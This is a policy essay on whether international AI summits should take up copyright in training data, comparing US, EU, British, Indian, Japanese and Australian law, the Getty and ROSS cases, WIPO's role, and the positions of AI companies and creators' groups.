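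It is hard to say how far this helps novelists, because ROSS's system wrote no text and the company openly meant to replace the product it had copied. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Lawyers nonetheless expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance, a writers' group, calls the result a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

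The Trump administration has been clearer than the courts. In July 2025 the president said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every book or article a model learned from. In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House said it believed that training on copyrighted material was lawful, but that the courts should decide. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rightsholders negotiate collectively without breaking competition law, but took no position on when developers need a licence. The administration therefore accepts payments that companies negotiate with each other but opposes a general obligation to pay.

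### India's compulsory royalty

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed a mandatory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and rightsholders could not opt out. In return, developers would pay a share of the revenue from their models, including revenue from outside India, but would owe nothing until they began to earn money from a model. A government-appointed body would set the rate, and a new central organisation would collect the money and pass it on through bodies representing each type of creator.

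The committee argued that individual negotiations would be too slow and expensive, and that an opt-out would be of little use to small creators who might not know it existed. Its scheme addresses both problems but removes creators' right to refuse. The collecting organisation would also have the difficult task of deciding how much of a model's revenue was due to a film song and how much to a newspaper article.

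Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, had a member on the committee and dissented. It compared the royalty to a tax on innovation and wanted a text-and-data-mining exception with an opt-out, much like the European one. The scheme was still a proposal when the New Delhi summit met in February 2026, and it would require amending India's Copyright Act.

Japan has the most permissive law. Since 2019 it has allowed commercial training without permission, payment or an opt-out, except where this would unreasonably harm the rightsholder. By contrast, Australia's government ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception in October 2025, so developers who train there still need a licence.

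### A model trained in America on French novels

Suppose a company downloads a thousand French novels to servers in Virginia, trains a language model there and offers it to customers in Britain.

American law governs the downloading and the training. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, the United States must protect French novels as it protects American ones, so the novelist, or her publisher if it holds the rights, could sue there. The company would plead fair use, but that defense would be weaker if it had used a pirate site. A foreign author can sue without registering her book at the US Copyright Office, but without timely registration she cannot claim the damages set by statute, up to $150,000 a book, that make such cases worth bringing. The Anthropic settlement likewise covered only registered books, so a French novelist whose book was not registered would have received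 nothing from it, even if the book was in the pirated library.

French law would apply to any copies the company made in France, for example if a contractor scanned the books in Paris, but not to copying in Virginia. The Darcos bill would not change that, because a presumption that the company used a novel does not determine which country's law applies. The AI Act would apply only if the company also offered the model in the EU.

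Britain requires a licence for commercial training, but *Getty Images v Stability AI* suggests that this requirement would not help the novelist. Getty, a picture agency, sued the developer of Stable Diffusion in London in 2023, alleging that it had trained the model on millions of Getty's photographs. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

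Getty was left with the less direct argument that Stable Diffusion, which people in Britain could download, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. British law also forbids importing such copies. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store the photographs. Getty won only limited findings about its trade marks, which had appeared as watermarks on some generated images.

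Getty took the copyright point to the Court of Appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* points out that the appeal cannot resolve everything. Most obviously, it cannot decide the training claim, which Getty abandoned. A win for Getty would still matter a great deal, because developers could then be liable for bringing a model into Britain, wherever they trained it.

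The novelist might also have a stronger case than Getty if the model had memorised her book. A week after the London judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word, and that the EU's mining exception did not cover this. If the chatbot printed whole pages of the novel for a reader in Leeds, whoever held the British rights could sue over that output. But if the company kept the weights in Virginia and the chatbot never quoted the book, it is hard to see what she could sue for in Britain.

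On these facts nobody would be paid automatically. The novelist would have to win or settle an American lawsuit, or the company would have to choose to buy a licence. Under India's proposal, the company would owe a royalty if it sold the model in India, regardless of where it had trained it, though a French novelist's share would depend on arrangements that do not yet exist.

### What governments would give up

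Endorsing a summit text would not change any of these laws, but it could put a government publicly at odds with its own policy.

| Government | A text requiring prior permission | A text requiring payment |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Would mean replacing the opt-out in the 2019 directive | Would mean adding a right to payment that the directive lacks |
| France | Could not be carried out alone, because the directive binds France | Would probably need EU legislation, unless voluntary licences were enough |
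| Britain | Would match current law, but rule out a commercial exception | Would match a licensing system, but rule out free use with an opt-out |
| United States | Would contradict the administration's view that training is lawful | Would contradict the president's objection to a general duty to pay |
| India | Would conflict with the proposed mandatory licence | Would support the proposal, over the technology industry's objections |
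| Japan | Would mean narrowing its exception | Would mean charging for uses that are now free |
| Australia | Would match current policy | Would match current policy, if payment came through licences |

What Britain and Australia would have to do if they signed also depends on whether the text covers models trained abroad. They could sign a text that excluded those models without doing much for their own authors, whose books developers may well be copying in America. If the text covered them, both countries would have to regulate imported models, which neither country's copyright law clearly does.

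Of the summit hosts, France and India have shown the most interest in payment, but they would struggle to agree on a text because French creators' organisations insist on authorisation, which India's proposal would abolish. Both governments could accept a sentence about "fair remuneration", but the United States would have reason to object to it. The EU could most easily accept a promise to respect opt-outs, since it already requires that, but this would do little for the novelist in the example.

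## Arguments for and against using the summits

The 38 organisations behind the Culture and Innovation charter also explained why they had brought it to Paris. In a statement on the website of the International Publishers Association, they wrote that the issue "transcends borders", cited the G7, the G20 and international treaties as evidence, and concluded that the summit had "a special responsibility". The fullest version of their case has four premises:

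1. Developers train models across borders, so a country cannot deal with the problem alone.
2. The summits gather the governments and companies that could make commitments.
3. Governments have already accepted the principle, in the G7's Hiroshima code and in a 2024 UN resolution.
4. Hosts who put jobs and energy on the agenda cannot exclude copyright as off-topic.

Neither the charter nor the statement includes the last premise, but supporters could fairly add it because the summits' agenda has widened so much since Bletchley.

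### Borders and the people in the room

Training crosses borders, and a company that trains in Virginia on French novels largely escapes French copyright law. A summit declaration would not change that. The measures most likely to reach such a company apply to selling AI rather than training it, as with the EU's AI Act and India's proposed royalty, and a large market can adopt them alone. A small country needs allies more, because a developer could stop selling there. The fact that training crosses borders is therefore a reason for states to cooperate, but not necessarily at a summit.

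Summits also attract the right people. Sixteen companies signed the safety commitments at Seoul. Before Paris, a working group on governance that included 29 states, seven technology companies, six international organisations and ten civil society groups met for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. The statement lists issues ranging from competition and military use to "linguistic and cultural preservation", but does not mention copyright. Some of the people who could have drafted a text on training data therefore had months to do it, but either nobody pressed the subject or it was left out of the summary.

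### What governments have already accepted

In October 2023, the G7 governments agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which recommends eleven actions. Under the last, which covers data, developers "are encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content", and should comply with the law. The code is voluntary, and countries may implement it in different ways.

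The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution without a vote, after the United States led the drafting. In the passage the charter quotes, states encourage similar safeguards "where appropriate and relevant" and "while promoting innovation".

Governments have agreed that developers should respect whatever rights the law gives creators, but not that creators should have a right to refuse the use of their work for training or to be paid for it. A company that believes fair use covers its training could accept this, and so could Japan, a G7 member that lets developers train without asking or paying. The strongest later wording in SAA's copy of the charter comes from the G7's culture ministers, who changed "encouraged" to "strongly encouraged" in September 2024.

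Developers can report to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, on how they follow the code. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists 19 organisations in the first round. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school, but not Meta, Mistral or the Chinese developers. One question on the form is "How does your organization protect intellectual property, including copyright-protected content?"

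A company could answer the question by describing filters that stop its model from reciting song lyrics, without naming a work or saying whether it paid anyone. Ana Ramalho, Google's copyright counsel, said at a meeting of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, that copyright exceptions allow training and that companies should also work towards good practices. That would be an adequate answer, though it does not concede that companies need permission to train on copyrighted works.

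The OECD publishes the reports in full without verifying them. According to Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, the OECD's analysis found that the reports varied widely, partly because the form is so unstructured. A review by Brookings, a US think tank, also identified verification as a weakness. The reports may show what companies are willing to say about copyright, but a novelist could not rely on them to find out whether a developer had used her book.

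### Jobs, energy and copyright

Copyright is not off-topic, since the summits have already taken up jobs and energy. That does not show that a summit would achieve anything on copyright. The Paris summit's work on energy led to an observatory partly because the International Energy Agency was available to help run it, and because measuring electricity use did not require any country to change its law.

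Something similar was possible for training data. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, released a report on data scraping and intellectual property on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened (OECD, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, 2025). Governments could have asked for a follow-up study without settling whether developers must pay.

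### Would copyright crowd out severe risks?

Several people complained that the Paris summit neglected the dangers of advanced AI. Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks, democracies' lead in AI and economic change. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted the next summit to "reset the conversation" around secure and controllable AI.

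Neither blamed copyright in the remarks Davies reports, and no identifiable person has argued that copyright displaced safety. That claim would be hard to defend for Paris, where copyright got so little attention. Amodei's own list also went beyond safety.

The worry applies more to a future declaration. Negotiators have limited time and could spend a disproportionate amount of it on a paragraph about payment. A panel or a separate company charter would avoid most of this problem.

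### Would WIPO be a better place?

WIPO has a much stronger legal claim to the subject than a summit does, because it administers the Berne Convention and its member states can negotiate new copyright treaties. But it is hard to find anyone arguing that summits should therefore leave copyright alone. The International Authors Forum evidently saw no need to choose between them, since it signed the Paris charter and also praised WIPO as a "neutral convenor" in its *IAF Intervention at WIPO’s AIII Launch*.

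So far WIPO has mostly hosted discussions. It held its first Global Forum on IP and AI in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战* that WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, asked how creators, developers and the public could reach workable licensing and payment arrangements. Participants discussed AI training and broadly agreed that the system needed a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. Wang reports no decision, and the forum could not have made a binding one. WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* states that the event "does not have a norm-setting function" and leaves decisions to the agency's standing committees.

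According to WIPO, its copyright committee has held information sessions on AI. If the committee began negotiating a treaty on AI, creators might wait a long time for it. By 2025, the committee had spent more than 25 years discussing a broadcasting treaty without finishing one.

WIPO's other new body, the AI Infrastructure Interchange, dates from March 2026 and deals with technical matters such as watermarks and digital identifiers. It "will not set policy or legal standards", according to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange*. WIPO's *Framework for the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Technical Exchange Network (TEN)* (2026) bars members of the Interchange's expert network from policy advocacy and excludes lawyers and lobbyists unless they can show that they would contribute to technical discussions. The network decides by consensus and produces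 papers and guidelines, but has no mandate to build anything.

These experts can consider, among other subjects, how rightsholders could express their preferences and how developers could provide information about training content. A common format for opt-outs could help a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of sites, even though the experts could not make developers obey it. *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*, an analysis of WIPO's strategy, notes that the technical work began months before member states met at the forum, and raises the question of how far technical choices will influence later policy.

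WIPO has the authority that summits lack, but its members have not used it to address training data. A summit could ask them to do so, or ask the experts to produce an opt-out format by a certain date. The request would not be binding, but it would give campaigners a deadline to cite. Geneva would be a convenient place to make it, since WIPO is based there.

### Disagreement between states and unfinished court cases

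Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, the search for a common denominator often leads to "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". The clause on intellectual property fits that description well. Singh and Verdier also called their group's discussions about reconciling global rules with national preferences "inconclusive".

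States can say something useful without agreeing on everything. They could support a common opt-out format while keeping different rules on when developers must obey an opt-out. They could also ask companies to disclose their main data sources without deciding whether the copying was lawful.

Creators might not welcome a more ambitious agreement. The law professor Matthew Sag, who defends broad copyright exceptions for AI training, sees no true consensus between countries but an emerging equilibrium (*Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, 2025). If that equilibrium favours exceptions, a declaration recording it would suit developers better than creators.

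A related objection is that a common rule would prejudge national laws and pending court cases. No government is known to have given this as its reason for keeping copyright out of a declaration. The White House comes closest, with its view that American courts should decide whether training is lawful. A non-binding text would not stop the courts from doing so, since judges would still apply the four fair-use factors. The text could embarrass a government that is changing its law, as Britain was during the Paris summit, but ministers could avoid that by limiting it to disclosure.

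Some participants are unwilling to leave the matter to judges. Sag wants the US government to be ready to act if the courts reject fair use. OpenAI asked the government to weigh in on litigation where "pro-innovation principles are at risk".

### What the AI companies want

OpenAI made that request in March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. In the company's submission, Lehane (2025) argues that if Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data and American ones lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Lehane also says the EU's opt-out makes the supply of data unpredictable, especially for "smaller, newer entrants with limited budgets".

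The concern about small firms is reasonable, because a start-up cannot afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers as OpenAI can. But the difficulty depends on how developers pay. India's proposed revenue share would not give a start-up a large bill at the outset. Individually negotiated licences, which the Culture and Innovation charter encourages, would be much harder for small firms.

The argument about China could also support an international agreement. If paying for data puts American firms at a disadvantage only because Chinese firms do not pay, a rule that covered both would remove the disadvantage. The summits are among the few meetings where both governments have endorsed the same text. Lehane considers China unlikely to respect other countries' copyright rules, and checking what data a Chinese laboratory had used for training would be difficult. That is a serious problem for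 a payment rule, but less so for an opt-out format or a study.

In a submission quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Google supported exceptions that "allow for the use of copyrighted, publicly available material for AI training". In its February 2025 response to the British consultation, Google (2025) said that a copyright framework that supports innovation and creativity was a "strong predictor" of leadership in AI, and that it was "no coincidence" that innovation had taken root in countries with fair use or a commercial mining exception. The evidence for this is thin. Japan has had one of the world's most permissive laws since 2019, yet the leading developers are American and Chinese, and China's copyright statute has no general mining exception. Capital, chips and researchers seem at least as important.

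Both companies wanted the US government to engage with the subject abroad. Lehane asked it to shape "international policy discussions around copyright and AI" and to prevent "less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms". Google wanted an "active international economic policy" to support AI innovation, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*. If creators get copyright onto a summit's agenda, the United States may therefore argue there for broader exceptions.

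### Authors who favour sharing

Some creators object to tighter rules for other reasons. Authors Alliance (2025), which also responded to the administration's request, represents writers who want to "serve the public good by sharing their creations broadly". A general permission requirement could be a nuisance to a researcher who wants anyone to be able to analyse her articles, even if it helped a novelist.

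Creative Commons, whose standard licences let people share their work freely, has a more mixed position. It reports that some creators have begun choosing stricter licences, or hesitate to share at all, because they want more control over AI training. It thinks a general move to its most restrictive licence would be misguided, and would rather develop clear signals that let people state how others may reuse their work. This is close to the charter's demand that developers respect rightsholders' "express wishes". But Creative Commons preferred local solutions and cooperation between countries to a single global structure, and did not ask the Paris summit for a worldwide rule.

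### The Paris Commitment

In 2026 CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, adopted its own declaration, the Paris Commitment, at its centenary assembly, before more than 450 creators, policymakers and industry representatives. The German collecting society GEMA summarises the declaration's four principles: protection of human creativity and cultural diversity; transparency, licensing and fair payment in AI; support for collective management of rights; and government action to safeguard creators.

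The signatories GEMA names include CISAC president Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, Indian lyricist Javed Akhtar and South African singer Yvonne Chaka Chaka. None of them represents an AI developer. CISAC could write the text without bargaining with governments or companies, but governments and companies did not have to accept any obligation. The Commitment, which anyone can sign, may help gather public support. It has the same gap on payment as the 2025 charter, because most of its signatories would receive the money.

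### If Paris had adopted the charter

Even if the Paris summit had adopted the Culture and Innovation charter word for word and the United States had signed, the text would still have been non-binding, so its effect on developers would have depended on what governments did next.

*Respect for rightsholders' express wishes.* Developers in the EU already had to obey valid opt-outs. "Diligently seeking" those wishes would have been somewhat more demanding, because developers might have had to look beyond machine-readable notices. Rightsholders could also have quoted the charter to the experts then drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's final copyright chapter, reproduced by the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, takes account of a provider's size in commitments that require proportionate measures. American developers relying on fair use could have carried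 on as before. India, which co-chaired the summit, would have had to explain why its commerce ministry's committee later proposed a licence that rightsholders could not refuse.

A fresh commitment to full transparency about the works used might have made the biggest practical difference in Europe, where the European Commission had not yet published its template for summaries of training content. The version it issued in July 2025 covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but does not require a list of every work. The commitment would have strengthened the case for more detail, although developers would have objected that the extra detail exposed trade secrets. In the United States, Congress would have had to pass a law to create a general federal duty to disclose. In India, transparency would have made the proposed royalty easier to distribute.

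Developers in the EU and the United States could already buy licences, and some did. Encouragement to seek licences would not have given developers a new reason to buy one if they thought the law let them train for free. In India, the words "duly negotiated" would have counted against a compulsory licence.

If governments had endorsed the charter's principle of "appropriate and fair remuneration", the EU would have needed legislation to give authors a right to payment for uses that its mining exception allows. The US government would have contradicted itself by July 2025, when the president rejected a general duty to pay. The principle would probably have made no difference to American developers. Indian officials could have cited it in support of their royalty, since the charter does not say who should decide what is fair.

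A declaration creates no legal sanctions. The EU can fine companies that break the AI Act's copyright duties, and courts in all three places can act against infringement, but no court could penalise a developer for failing to seek a licence it did not legally need. This principle would have had an effect only if governments treated it as a promise to legislate.

A developer in any of these places would therefore have owed creators nothing new when the summit closed, though a year later a developer in the EU might have had to fill in a longer form.

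### Does mentioning intellectual property cost signatures?

The United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that mentioned intellectual property, but removing that mention would not have addressed Britain's stated concerns about security and governance or Vice President Vance's warning about regulation. Tegmark thought the statement's weakness had led countries to reject it, which fits Britain's explanation better than Vance's speech.

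Governments do not always give their real reasons, so either country may have privately objected to the clause. But the clause required nothing of them, so it probably did not keep either from signing.

A text requiring permission or payment would contradict the Trump administration's policy, and OpenAI has asked the administration to resist such rules abroad. The United States would very likely refuse to sign, and the text would then reach most of the largest developers only through the foreign markets where they sell. But the wording would lose the host an American signature only if the United States would otherwise have signed. The United States did not sign at Paris anyway, so stronger wording on copyright there might not have lost any American support.
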